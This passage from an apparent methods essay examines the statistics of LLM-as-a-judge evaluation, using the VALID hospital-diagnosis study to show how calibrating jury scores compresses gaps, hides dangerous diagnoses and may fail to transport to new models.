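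*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an output has several correct ratings but graders must choose one. People and models may choose differently, so a judge can lose marks for a rating that the people would also have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues found that the judges that do best under forced choice can be among the worst when the validation allows more than one correct rating.

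Disagreement among experts about which part of an answer matters most is also a problem for calibration. If half of all experts would score a diagnosis 2 because of its differential and the other half would score it 4 because of its main finding, their average is 3, a score none of them would give. Collecting more scores would not resolve the disagreement, but clearer instructions might.

### When a fallible panel is good enough

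An expert panel can provide a useful common scale without being right about everything. If it is equally lenient toward every model, the gaps between models stay the same, as with a jury's offset. But the panels must use the scale in roughly the same way, and the strict ones must not grade mostly one model. VALID reduced the risk of such an imbalance by randomly choosing which model's diagnosis each panel scored.

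Leniency matters much more for absolute claims. A hospital can treat a mean score of 4.0 as safe enough only if it understands a 4 the same way the panel does.

Wrong reference diagnoses can distort comparisons too. Suppose the panel's diagnosis is wrong for 5% of patients, and a model that gets those patients right loses three points each time. Its mean falls by 0.15, while a model that makes the same mistakes as the panel loses nothing. The best models are likely to be among those that lose the most. In VALID, GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.11 points on the raw composite score, and reference errors of this size could hide or reverse such a lead. They are much less likely to explain the 0.85-point gap between GPT-5.1 and the ward.

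## What raw and calibrated scores each show and hide

VALID reports two sets of averages for the ten models and the ward, one from the jury's raw scores and one from its calibrated scores. The three-part score is the composite from the earlier rankings (40% diagnosis, 20% differential diagnosis, 40% safety). The four-part score adds reasoning (30% diagnosis, 10% differential diagnosis, 30% reasoning, 30% safety). The ward has no four-part score because its records did not include the doctors' reasoning.

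| System | Cases | Three-part, raw | Three-part, calibrated | Four-part, raw | Four-part, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 288 | 3.35 | 4.01 | 3.41 | 4.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 3.28 | 3.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 298 | 3.22 | 3.95 | 3.32 | 4.01 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 287 | 3.19 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.99 |
| o3 | 290 | 3.19 | 3.94 | 3.25 | 3.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 197 | 3.17 | 3.93 | 3.27 | 3.97 |
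| Grok 4.1 | 288 | 2.93 | 3.80 | 3.01 | 3.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 300 | 2.92 | 3.80 | 2.97 | 3.83 |
| o4-mini | 291 | 2.88 | 3.77 | 2.92 | 3.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 195 | 2.87 | 3.76 | 2.92 | 3.80 |
| Ward | 300 | 2.50 | 3.57 | – | – |

### Smaller gaps between the averages

Calibration raised every average, the low ones most. On the three-part score, the ward's average rose by 1.07 points and GPT-5.1's by 0.66, so GPT-5.1's lead over the ward fell from 0.85 to 0.44 points. The gap between the best and worst models fell from 0.48 to 0.25, and the worst model's lead over the ward fell from 0.37 to 0.19.

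All three gaps shrank by about half. In fact, a straight line,

calibrated average = 3.57 + 0.52 × (raw average − 2.50),

reproduces all the calibrated three-part averages to within about 0.02 points. For these averages, calibration therefore worked much like a change of units, in which one raw point became about half a point on the panels' scale. The smaller gaps do not make the models' lead over the ward less certain, because a line like this also halves the random variation in the averages.

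Calibration raises the ward's average from 2.50, below the midpoint of the scale, to 3.57, above it, which changes the impression of its absolute quality. The raw average reflects the jury's strict standard, and only the calibrated average estimates how the panels would have scored the ward.

The researchers report that calibration narrows the gap between best and worst from 29% to 13%. These percentages appear to compare GPT-5.1's averages on all its cases (3.35 raw, 4.01 calibrated) with the ward's averages on only the 161 disputed cases (2.39 raw, 3.50 calibrated), since (3.35 − 2.39)/3.35 is 29% and (4.01 − 3.50)/4.01 is 13%. With the ward's averages for all 300 cases, the figures are 25% and 11%.

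Percentages are also a poor way to express gaps on this scale. Calibration shrinks the gap and raises the score it is divided by, so the percentage falls proportionally more than the gap does. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If the same five grades ran from 0 to 4, the raw gap between GPT-5.1 and the ward would still be 0.85 points, but it would be 36% of GPT-5.1's score instead of 25%.

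Medical Brief's news article *SA doctors beaten by AI in hospital study* reports a 15% variation in performance between the cheapest and most expensive models. That figure matches the raw gap between the best and worst models, which falls to 6% after calibration. The cheapest model per case, Grok 4.1, scored 9% below the most expensive, Gemini 3 Pro, on raw scores and 4% below it on calibrated scores.

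Whether a hospital looks at raw or calibrated scores can affect which model it buys. Grok 4.1 cost about one US cent per case, roughly a fifteenth as much as GPT-5.1. Its three-part score was 13% lower than GPT-5.1's before calibration and 5% lower after it. The researchers quote the 13% when they discuss cost, but their chart of performance against cost uses calibrated scores, which make the cheap models look closer to the best.

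### A change of order that may be a misprint

The three-part averages have the same order before and after calibration, apart from ties. On the four-part score, o3 trails Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.25 to 3.28 before calibration and appears to overtake it afterward, with 3.99 to Gemini's 3.98.

The published results for subsets of the cases contradict this change. After calibration, o3 averaged 4.03 on 134 randomly drawn cases and 3.91 on 156 disputed ones. Its average over all 290 should therefore be

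(134 × 4.03 + 156 × 3.91) / 290 = 3.97,

not 3.99. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives 3.99, although the main table has 3.97. All the other models' figures agree with their subsets to within rounding. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the entries for o3 and Sonnet. A separate table of the 195 cases that every model answered supports this, since Sonnet's calibrated average there is 3.99 and o3 is still behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

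With the two entries swapped back, o3 stays behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini both move ahead of o3 by about 0.01 points. Calibration does change the order for this set of scores, as uneven steps in the curve can, but the changes are far too small to show which model is better. If scores for individual cases have a standard deviation of about 1 and a correlation of 0.59 between models, the difference between two models' raw averages over 290 cases has a standard error of about 0.05 points. Before calibration, the models in third to sixth place were all within 0.03 points of one another.

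### Why calibration compresses the range

The researchers attribute the narrower range to calibration raising scores towards the scale's maximum of 5, but this can't be the main reason. A maximum would mostly bring the best models' scores closer together, yet the gap between the two lowest averages, Claude Opus 4.1's and the ward's, also shrank by half.

As in the earlier worked example, the main reason is that the jury can predict only part of the variation in the panels' scores. If y is the panel's score and f(x) is the calibrated score for an output with raw score x, then on the calibration sample

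variance of y = variance of f(x) + mean of (y − f(x))².

Calibrated scores keep the first term on the right and leave out the second.

On VALID's safety scale, the calibrated jury's RMSE was 1.33, so its mean squared error was about 1.77. The jury's rank correlation of 0.51 suggests that it predicts about a quarter of the variance in the panels' scores. If so, the error accounts for the other three quarters, which gives the panels' scores a variance of about 2.4 and the calibrated scores a variance of about 0.6. The standard deviations are then about 1.5 and 0.8, so the calibrated safety scores are spread only about half as widely as the panels' scores.

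Leaving out the second term does not bias an average over the calibration sample, because the differences between y and f(x) cancel, but it can bias a comparison between models. Suppose a jury is exactly one point too strict and also makes random errors whose variance equals that of the panel's scores. The best-fitting line then has a slope of 0.5, because half the variance in the jury's scores comes from random errors. If the panel's averages for two models differ by 0.8, the jury's raw averages will also differ by about 0.8, since the random errors cancel over many outputs, but the calibrated averages will differ by only about 0.4.

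In that example the raw gap is right and the calibrated gap is too small. The curve adjusts every low score as if it were partly due to chance, even when the model's outputs really are worse. So the true gap between GPT-5.1 and the ward in VALID could be larger than 0.44 points. Panel scores for both systems would settle the question, but the panels scored only 30 ward diagnoses and none of GPT-5.1's. The average of 30 such scores would have a standard error of roughly 0.2 points, nearly half the calibrated gap.

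### How the dangerous diagnoses disappeared

Averages can also hide rare but serious errors, so the researchers counted the cases in which each system scored below a danger threshold of 2 for raw scores and 2.5 for calibrated ones.

| System | Raw score below 2 | Calibrated score below 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 of 300 (10%) | 4 (1.3%) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28 of 287 (10%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29 of 288 (10%) | 1 (0.3%) |
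| Gemini 3 Pro | 33 of 298 (11%) | 3 (1.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 of 197 (11%) | 0 |
| o3 | 33 of 290 (11%) | 3 (1.0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45 of 300 (15%) | 4 (1.3%) |
| Grok 4.1 | 47 of 288 (16%) | 4 (1.4%) |
| o4-mini | 51 of 291 (18%) | 5 (1.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35 of 195 (18%) | 4 (2.1%) |
| Ward, randomly drawn cases | 28 of 139 (20%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Ward, disputed cases | 37 of 161 (23%) | 4 (2.5%) |

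Calibration lowered the rate for the ten models together from 12.9% to 1.0%. It lowered the ward's rate over all 300 cases from 22% to 1.7%, slightly below Claude Opus 4.1's calibrated rate. The raw counts clearly separate the ward from the best models, but the calibrated counts are too small to rank the ward or the models.

The calibrated averages understate how much more often Grok 4.1 received low scores than GPT-5.1. Each model answered 288 cases. In the raw counts, Grok had 47 low scores and GPT-5.1 had 29, a difference of 62%, but Grok's calibrated average was only 5% lower.

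It is unclear which score the researchers counted. Their text describes the patient safety score, but the table caption describes the three-part composite. The published figures don't show which is correct, because the researchers give calibrated averages only for the composites.

Which diagnoses count as dangerous can depend on whether the composite or the safety score is used. A diagnosis that scores 3 for accuracy, 3 for the differential and 1 for safety has a composite of 2.2, so it would not count as dangerous even though the jury rated it as potentially fatal. A diagnosis that scores 1, 1 and 3 has a composite of 1.8 and would count, although its safety score is moderate. A count of dangerous diagnoses should therefore use the safety score.

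Another problem is that the table counts only scores below 2. The jury's instructions define a safety score of 2 as probable major harm, and the researchers list the proportion of cases with safety scores of 2 or lower among their outcomes. If the table uses safety scores, it leaves out every diagnosis that all three jurors scored as 2.

The higher threshold for calibrated scores did not offset the rise in scores from calibration. The researchers note that scores rose by about a point, so a calibrated 2.5 is comparable to a raw 1.5 and is a stricter definition of danger. The straight line for the averages suggests an even larger difference. If it also held for individual low scores, a raw 2 would become about 3.3, and a threshold of 3.3 would flag roughly the same diagnoses as a raw threshold of 2.

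Neither threshold shows how many diagnoses the panels would have considered dangerous. A juror's lowest possible calibrated score is the panels' average score for the outputs that juror scored lowest. If that average were 2.6, none of the juror's calibrated scores could fall below 2.5, even if the panels had scored half of those outputs 1 or 2.

### Calibrating the probability of danger

In the 18-output example used earlier to explain isotonic regression, both the raw and the calibrated scores give the wrong number of low-scoring outputs. The panel scored two outputs at 2 or below, while the juror gave six outputs raw scores that low. The calibrated scores run from 2.5 to 4.5, so none of them is 2 or below.

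A better method is to calibrate the probability that the panel would give a dangerous score:

1. Replace each panel score with 1 if it is 2 or lower, and with 0 otherwise.
2. Fit an isotonic curve to these ones and zeros. This curve may never rise as the juror's score rises, because a better score should not mean more danger.
3. Use the curve to give each new output a probability, and average the probabilities to estimate the share of dangerous outputs.

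| Juror's score | Outputs | Panel score 2 or below | Observed share | Fitted probability | Expected dangerous outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 11% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 11% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

The observed share rises from 0% to 20% between juror scores 2 and 3, so the algorithm pools those nine outputs. One of the nine was dangerous, which gives a probability of 1/9, or 11%. The expected numbers in the last column add up to 2, matching the panel's count.

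The estimate requires averaging the probabilities as they are. Counting only the outputs with a probability above 50% would again find no dangerous ones, because it would discard the many small probabilities that make up half the total. The method estimates how many outputs are dangerous, but it can't identify which of the nine outputs with an 11% probability is dangerous.

The probability curve can also reveal a high danger rate in a model with a good average score. In the earlier example of two models that change places, model A's two outputs both have a juror score of 3, and model B's have scores of 1 and 4. Model B has the higher calibrated average, 3.45 against 3.33, but its estimated danger rate is 25% (the average of 50% and 0%), compared with 11% for model A.

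### What VALID's panels considered dangerous

The panels' scores suggest that the calibrated danger rates in VALID are much too low. The severe-error rates that Rouillard and colleagues published imply that the panels gave about 95 of the 330 diagnoses in the calibration sample (29%) a safety score of 1 or 2.

That rate does not apply directly to the diagnoses in the main comparison. Both sets cover the same 300 patients, but 131 of the 300 AI diagnoses that the panels scored came from models outside the final ten, including 23 from the small and older GPT-4o Mini. The panels scored no diagnoses from four of the final ten, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

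The panels may also have scored diagnoses made with less information. Until late in the study, the models received images of the radiology reports that were too small to read. The researchers discovered this during the tie-breaker analysis and reran the ten models with readable reports. According to Rouillard and colleagues, none of the AI diagnoses in the main comparison are in the calibration sample, so the panels probably scored diagnoses from the earlier runs. The unreadable reports lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw four-part average from 3.28 to 2.90.

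The ten models in the main comparison were therefore probably safer than the panels' sample. But even if their true danger rate were only half the sample's, it would be about 14%, far above the 1.0% in the calibrated table. The raw rate of 12.9% would be close to that 14%, but partly by chance, because the jury's strictness raises the raw count, excluding scores of exactly 2 lowers it, and the two effects need not cancel.

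The researchers could estimate the danger rate better from scores they already have. About 95 dangerous diagnoses and 235 others should be enough to fit a probability curve for a five-point safety scale. They could then apply the curve to the jury's raw safety scores to estimate each model's danger rate by the panels' definition. This estimate would still assume that the jury's scores relate to the panels' scores in the same way for the newer models.

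### The same error in the audit of workplace tasks

Lyu and Thompson measured this problem for the 32 judge configurations with nearly complete scores. They split the tasks into the same five parts as in their test of average scores, then tried several ways to estimate the share of acceptable responses, those rated 7 or more out of 9.

| Method | Median error (percentage points) | Largest error (percentage points) |
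|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, counted as acceptable at 7 | 24.0 | 58.1 |
| Constant shift, then counted at 7 | 11.2 | 35.2 |
| Straight line, then counted at 7 | 11.6 | 39.6 |
| Isotonic curve for the average, then counted at 7 | 10.7 | 39.6 |
| Isotonic curve for the probability of 7 or more | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Same probability for every response, no judge | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The calibrated average scores were almost exactly right, but an accurate average does not guarantee an accurate share of acceptable responses. Although calibration more than halved the median error in that share, it still left the error above 10 points. Isotonic regression was barely better than a constant shift, so a more flexible curve for the average does not solve the problem.

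Calibrating the probability of acceptance reduced the error to at most 0.1 points. As with the average scores, however, a constant did just as well without a judge, in this case the share of acceptable responses in the other four fifths of the tasks. A low error over the whole sample therefore doesn't show that the judge contributed anything.

A more useful test is whether the calibrated probabilities are right for groups with different rates, which in VALID would be the diagnosing models. For each model, the researchers could fit the curve without that model's diagnoses, use it to predict the model's danger rate, and compare the prediction with the rate in the panels' scores. A useful jury should come closer to the panels' rates than a constant would, since a constant would predict nearly the same rate for every model.

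VALID's panels scored too few diagnoses for this test to be precise. They scored 54 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than from any other model. If the true danger rate is 29%, the observed rate among 54 diagnoses has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. For the 23 diagnoses from GPT-4o Mini, the standard error is more than 9 points. The test could detect a large error by the jury about one model, but not an error of a few points.

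### Publishing both versions

A study that uses a calibrated jury should publish the raw and calibrated scores together, because readers need each to interpret the other. The raw scores show how the jury graded and let readers apply a different correction. The calibrated averages are estimates on the experts' scale. Estimating danger or pass rates requires a separate curve that maps jury scores to probabilities.

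VALID does much of this well, reporting both raw and calibrated averages. Rouillard and colleagues also publish the curves for every juror and scale, and the number of diagnoses each grader scored from each model. The main omission is the calibrated averages for diagnosis, differential, reasoning and safety, which would show how calibration changed each part of the composite.

Researchers should also choose the main measure, the version of the scores and any threshold before they see the results. VALID specified the weights of its two composites in advance, but its description of the outcomes does not identify either the raw or the calibrated version as the main one. It used raw scores for the main ranking, the head-to-head comparisons and the tie-breaker analysis, and calibrated scores for the cost charts. Reasonable choices can put the ward's rate of dangerous diagnoses at either 22% or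 1.7%, and a reader cannot tell whether the results influenced the choice of threshold.

A win rate avoids part of this problem because it depends mainly on which diagnosis scores higher for each patient. In their later abstract, Bassett and colleagues report that the models surpassed the ward in 60% to 80% of cases. But a win rate counts a narrow loss and a potentially fatal one the same. Bassett and colleagues mention remaining safety risks but give no rate for them, so a hospital could not learn from the win rates alone how often the models' diagnoses would endanger patients.

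Lyu and Thompson propose a six-item standard for studies that average or count LLM judges' scores. VALID meets some of the items better than others:

| Item | What to report | In VALID |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the decision | Whether the results concern single outputs, groups or whole systems, decided before choosing a judge | Composites for whole systems, with weights set in advance |
| Order | Accuracy with and without ties, and how often the judge states a preference; the effect of presentation order if outputs appear together | Rank correlations; head-to-head results leave out ties, often about 3% of cases |
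| Level and distribution | Bias with its uncertainty, the spread and full distribution of scores, and pass rates at several thresholds | Offsets with intervals and full distributions, but only one threshold for each version |
| Simple controls | Results from predictors such as group averages or word counts | No comparison with a constant |
| Uncertainty and human reliability | Intervals that respect how the data are grouped, and how consistent the human scores are | Intervals from resampled cases, and 30 diagnoses scored by a second panel |
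| Separate data for confirmation | A new test of any comparison that researchers chose after repeated looks at the data | Cross-validation within one sample, with no separate confirmation |

The third item would have helped most with VALID's danger rates. A graph of the share of diagnoses below each threshold would show how quickly the rate changes between 2 and 2.5 for the panels, the raw jury and the calibrated jury. Readers could then see that the panels scored 29% of their sample at 2 or below, while the calibrated jury had almost no scores in that range.

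The standard does not cover calibration, so a report also needs to give the calibrated value for each raw score, the number of expert-scored outputs that value is based on, and how often each model received each raw score. Readers could then recalculate a model's calibrated average under a different curve and check whether a close ranking depends on a step in the curve that only a few expert scores support.

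## Applying a calibration to new models and stating its uncertainty

A calibration saves expert time only if researchers can use it on outputs that no expert has scored. Many of those outputs come from models newer than the calibration sample. *Transport* is the condition that a calibration fitted on some models' outputs stays correct on average for another model's outputs.

### One curve, two models

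The curve from the 18-output example turns a juror's 3 into 3.33 and a 4 into 4.40. Suppose two new models, C and D, diagnose the same ten patients, and the juror gives each model five 3s and five 4s. A panel then scores all 20 diagnoses. The residual is the panel's score minus the calibrated score.

| Model | Panel's scores where the juror gave 3 | Panel's scores where the juror gave 4 | Panel's mean | Calibrated mean | Mean residual |
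|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3.90 | 3.87 | +0.03 |
| D | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 3.20 | 3.87 | −0.67 |

The curve is right for C but two thirds of a point too high for D. D might write in a confident, detailed style that the juror overrates. The patients and the juror's scores are the same for both models, so only the panel's scores can show the difference. Landesberg and Narayan stress that transport can fail in this way even when the prompts are identical.

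Transport concerns only the average. If the curve overrated D's 3s by half a point and underrated its 4s by half a point, the mean residual would be zero, although every calibrated score would be off. A tail rate could still be wrong. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a stricter check, which is to calculate the mean residual separately in ten bands of scores.

A judge's bias can also depend on how good a model is. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a weak judge can completely reverse the ranking of stronger models. For example, a judge without an answer key might get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model E gets the same 80 right plus 5 others, for a true score of 85, and model F gets the same 80 right plus 15 others, for a true score of 95. If the judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, E scores 95, because it matches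 the judge on the 80 questions both get right and the 15 both get wrong. F shares only 5 wrong answers with the judge, so it scores 85. No rising calibration curve can correct this ranking, because it would still give E the higher score.

The VALID jurors had the panel's diagnosis as an answer key, which makes such a reversal much less likely. They could still overrate or underrate a particular model's style of explanation.

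### Models that VALID's panels never scored

Rouillard and colleagues list how many outputs from each system the panels scored for the calibration sample. The last column below is a rough calculation that assumes residuals on the diagnosis scale have a standard deviation of 1 point, the calibrated jury's typical error.

| System | Outputs in the calibration sample | Outputs in the main comparison | Standard error of the mean residual |
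|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 300 | 0.14 |
| o3 | 47 | 290 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41 | 195 | 0.16 |
| Ward | 30 | 300 | 0.18 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 291 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 300 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3 | 287 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 288 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 | 298 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 197 | – |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 288 | – |

The four models with no outputs in the calibration sample produced 39% of the AI diagnoses in the main comparison. The sample does include outputs from related models, such as 32 from GPT-5 and 15 from Grok 4. Calibrating the scores for GPT-5.1 therefore requires assuming that the jury's scores relate to the panels' scores in about the same way for GPT-5.1 as for GPT-5 and the other models in the sample.

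The five-fold cross-validation did not test this assumption, because it split the sample by output, not by model. Refitting the curves with each model's outputs left out in turn, as suggested earlier for danger rates, would test it. If the mean residuals varied widely across the left-out models, the calibrated scores of the four missing models would also be doubtful.

Testing the calibration on GPT-5.1 would require new panel scores. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 for each new system. The 95% interval for GPT-5.1's mean residual would be about ±0.28 points with 50 scores and ±0.14 with 200. The narrower interval would be precise enough to check most of GPT-5.1's 0.44-point calibrated lead over the ward, although the ward's residual, from 30 outputs, is uncertain by ±0.36. Neither interval could confirm the order of the leading models, because their calibrated averages are within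 0.1 points of one another.

### Replacing a juror

A curve also applies to only one version of a juror and one prompt. VALID's curves are for the versions of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 that their vendors released between April and August 2025. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that absolute scores would probably change more than pairwise results if the judge model changed. Two versions of Claude Sonnet differed by 133 points out of 1,000 on Sunkavalli's essays.

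Suppose a new version of the juror in the 18-output example gives every output one point more, up to the maximum of 5, and researchers keep the old calibration curve. An output that used to get a 2 now gets a 3, and its calibrated score stays at 3.33. An output that used to get a 3 now gets a 4, and its calibrated score rises from 3.33 to 4.40. Even a uniform change in strictness therefore produces uneven errors, and the models whose outputs used to get the most 3s gain the most.

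Fixing this doesn't require new expert scores, because the researchers can have the new juror score the calibration sample and refit its curve to the panel scores they already have. If each juror has its own curve, as in VALID, the other jurors' curves can stay as they are. With a single curve for the jury's average, the researchers would have to refit it whenever any juror changed.

Refitting corrects for the new juror but doesn't show whether the new curve suits newer diagnosing models. Landesberg and Narayan recommend periodically repeating the residual test on new expert scores to catch gradual changes.

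### A test of transport with five systems

The main experiment in *Causal Judge Evaluation* tested whether a calibration fitted on one system worked for four others. Five systems answered the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena:

- Llama 3.3 70B
- the same model with a different random seed
- the same model with a different system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a system set up to give confusing, low-quality answers

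GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per score, was used in place of the expert. No people scored the answers, so the experiment tests the statistical method but not how well a calibration to human experts works on new systems.

Landesberg and Narayan fitted the curve on answers from the first system and calculated the mean residual for each of the others. Three showed no significant shift. The deliberately unhelpful system had a mean residual of −0.31, meaning that its calibrated scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.31 higher than GPT-5's, though it still ranked last.

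This system was an extreme case, but smaller failures can happen in ordinary use. When GPT-4o mini judged its own solutions to programming tasks, the calibrated scores were still 0.065 too high on average, a statistically significant error.

If a system fails the test, Landesberg and Narayan advise researchers to refit the curve with expert scores for that system or to report no average for it. With few expert scores, a system may pass despite a large shift because the shift is not statistically significant. Researchers should therefore report the mean residual with its interval, not only a pass or a fail.

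The experiment also shows how misleading intervals for raw scores can be. The usual 95% interval reflects only how many outputs the judge scored. In 50 runs, these intervals never contained the true value, because the judge's averages were off by about 0.08. Scoring more outputs only narrowed the intervals around the wrong number.

### Correcting the calibrated mean

To improve on the plain calibrated mean, Landesberg and Narayan add the mean residual to it:

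corrected mean = (1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ) + (1/m) Σ (Yⱼ − f₋ⱼ(Sⱼ)).

The first term is the ordinary calibrated mean, the average of f(Sᵢ) over all n of a model's outputs. Sᵢ is the judge's score for output i, and f(Sᵢ) is the calibrated score. The second term is the mean held-out residual over the m outputs that experts also scored, and it estimates how far the calibrated mean is from the experts' mean. Yⱼ is the expert score for output j, and f₋ⱼ is a curve fitted without output j or any other output for the same prompt.

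Suppose a juror scores 300 outputs from a new model and gives thirty 1s, sixty 2s, ninety 3s, ninety 4s and thirty 5s. With the curve from the 18-output example, the first term is

(30 × 2.5 + 150 × 3.33 + 90 × 4.4 + 30 × 4.5) / 300 = 3.69.

A panel then scores a random 40 of the 300. For these 40, the panel's mean is 3.40 and the calibrated mean is 3.65, so the mean residual is −0.25. The corrected mean for all 300 is 3.69 − 0.25 = 3.44.

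The corrected mean allows for differences between the panel's 40 outputs and the full 300, which the researchers would have missed if they had ignored the juror and reported the panel's 3.40. The 40 outputs have a slightly lower calibrated mean than the full set (3.65 against 3.69), which suggests that the panel happened to get slightly worse outputs than average.

The residuals have to come from held-out outputs because isotonic regression makes the residuals on its own calibration sample add up to zero. Lyu and Thompson point out that a correction computed from that sample would always be zero, however wrong the curve was. In the 18-output example, the output that the panel scored 1 has a calibrated score of 3.33 and a residual of −2.33. Refitting the curve without that output raises the calibrated score for a juror score of 3 to 3.75, and the residual becomes −2.75. Leaving out each of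 the 18 outputs in turn gives a mean residual of −0.03 instead of exactly zero.

To correct a failure of transport, researchers need expert scores for outputs from the model under test. Residuals from older models show only how well the curve fits those models. Researchers must also either choose the outputs at random or weight them to account for how likely each was to be chosen. More than half of VALID's reviewed cases were disputed, so an estimate for the hospital's ordinary patients would need such weights.

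### Refitting the curve in every bootstrap sample

The corrected mean has two sources of uncertainty. A different sample of prompts would give different outputs, and a different set of expert scores would give a different curve. Landesberg and Narayan capture both with a bootstrap:

1. Draw as many prompts as the study has, at random and with replacement, and keep all the outputs and expert scores that belong to each.
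2. Refit the curve to the expert scores in this draw.
3. Recalculate the corrected mean for each model.
4. Repeat the procedure 2,000 times. The middle 95% of a model's results form its interval.

Skipping the second step treats the curve as if it were known exactly, so the bootstrap leaves out the variation in the curve itself. In the 18-output example, leaving out one panel score moved the calibrated value of a jury score of 3 by 0.42 points. If half of a model's outputs had a jury score of 3, its calibrated mean would move by 0.21 points.

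The table shows the coverage of three kinds of 95% interval in four of the experiment's settings. The jackknife refits the curve repeatedly, leaving out one part of the expert scores each time, and adds the resulting variance, but it does not correct the mean.

| Outputs per system | Share with expert scores | Fixed curve | Jackknife | Refitted curve and corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25% | 43% | 86% | 97% |
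| 1,000 | 5% | 21% | 75% | 95% |
| 2,500 | 5% | 15% | 70% | 97% |
| 2,500 | 25% | 52% | 85% | 99% |

When experts scored 5% of 1,000 outputs, uncertainty about the calibration curve made up about 90% of the total variance. The coverage figures leave out the unhelpful system, so they show only that the intervals work when transport holds.

The curve's uncertainty also matters in VALID. On the diagnosis scale, residuals have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so with 330 expert scores, the curve contributes a standard error of roughly 0.055 to a typical model's calibrated mean. The calibrated scores have a standard deviation of about 0.9, so sampling 300 cases adds a standard error of 0.052. An interval computed by resampling only the cases would therefore be about 30% too narrow.

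Error in the calibration curve affects the gap between two models less than it affects each model's average, because it moves both averages in the same direction. Researchers should therefore calculate the gap within each bootstrap draw instead of comparing the models' separate intervals.

### Correcting yes-or-no verdicts

For yes-or-no verdicts, one correction works even if the new model is much better or worse than those in the calibration sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt it from a 1978 method for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. The correction uses the judge's *sensitivity*, q₁, which is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its *specificity*, q₀, which is the share of bad outputs that it rejects.

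If the judge passes a share p of all the outputs, the true share of good ones, θ, follows from the same relation that Jain and colleagues used to correct their 14 judges:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and half of a model's outputs are good, the judge passes 60% of all the outputs. The formula recovers the true share of good outputs as (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50%. Without the correction, this judge overstates any true share below 75% and understates any above it, so models look more alike than they are.

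The interval has to include the uncertainty in q₀ and q₁. If people label m₁ good and m₀ bad outputs, and the judge gives verdicts on n others, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

With 1,000 verdicts and 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% interval in the example is 50% ± 10 percentage points. Unlimited verdicts would narrow it only to ±9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. The usual interval for the uncorrected share is 60% ± 3, which excludes the true value.

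Lee and colleagues tested the method on the win rates of six models in Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and human votes on 10% of the comparisons for calibration. It reduced the average bias for all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of runs. But the intervals were wide, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points.

The advantage of this correction is that q₀ and q₁ need not change when the share of good outputs does. Suppose half of the outputs in a calibration sample are good, but 80% of a new model's are, and the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both. Five methods then give these estimates for the new model:

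| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw share | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 | 78% |
| Human labels in the calibration sample | – | 50% |
| Raw share plus the calibration sample's mean error | 0.78 + (0.50 − 0.60) | 68% |
| Calibrated probabilities | 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.125 | 61% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | (0.78 − 0.30) / 0.60 | 80% |

The fourth method is equivalent to isotonic regression on yes-or-no verdicts. In the calibration sample, 75% of the outputs that the judge passed were good, and so were 12.5% of those it rejected. Both figures are too low for the new model because more of its outputs are good. Transport therefore fails, even though the judge passes good and bad outputs at the same rates as before. The raw share is close to the truth only because this judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel when about 75% of outputs are good.

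If GPT-5.1 is better than most of the models in the calibration sample, the same problem could make VALID's calibrated scores for it too low.

Landesberg and Narayan compared the two approaches on 9,999 pairs of answers. When they set the share of wins to 30% or 70% in the calibration sample and left it at about 51% in the test set, isotonic calibration was off by 0.14 in one direction or the other. The sensitivity and specificity correction had an average error of less than 0.01. When the shares matched, isotonic calibration was much more precise, with intervals of ±0.015 against ±0.136. Isotonic calibration used the judge's graded scores, whereas the correction reduced them to yes or no and then divided by a small number, about 0.41.

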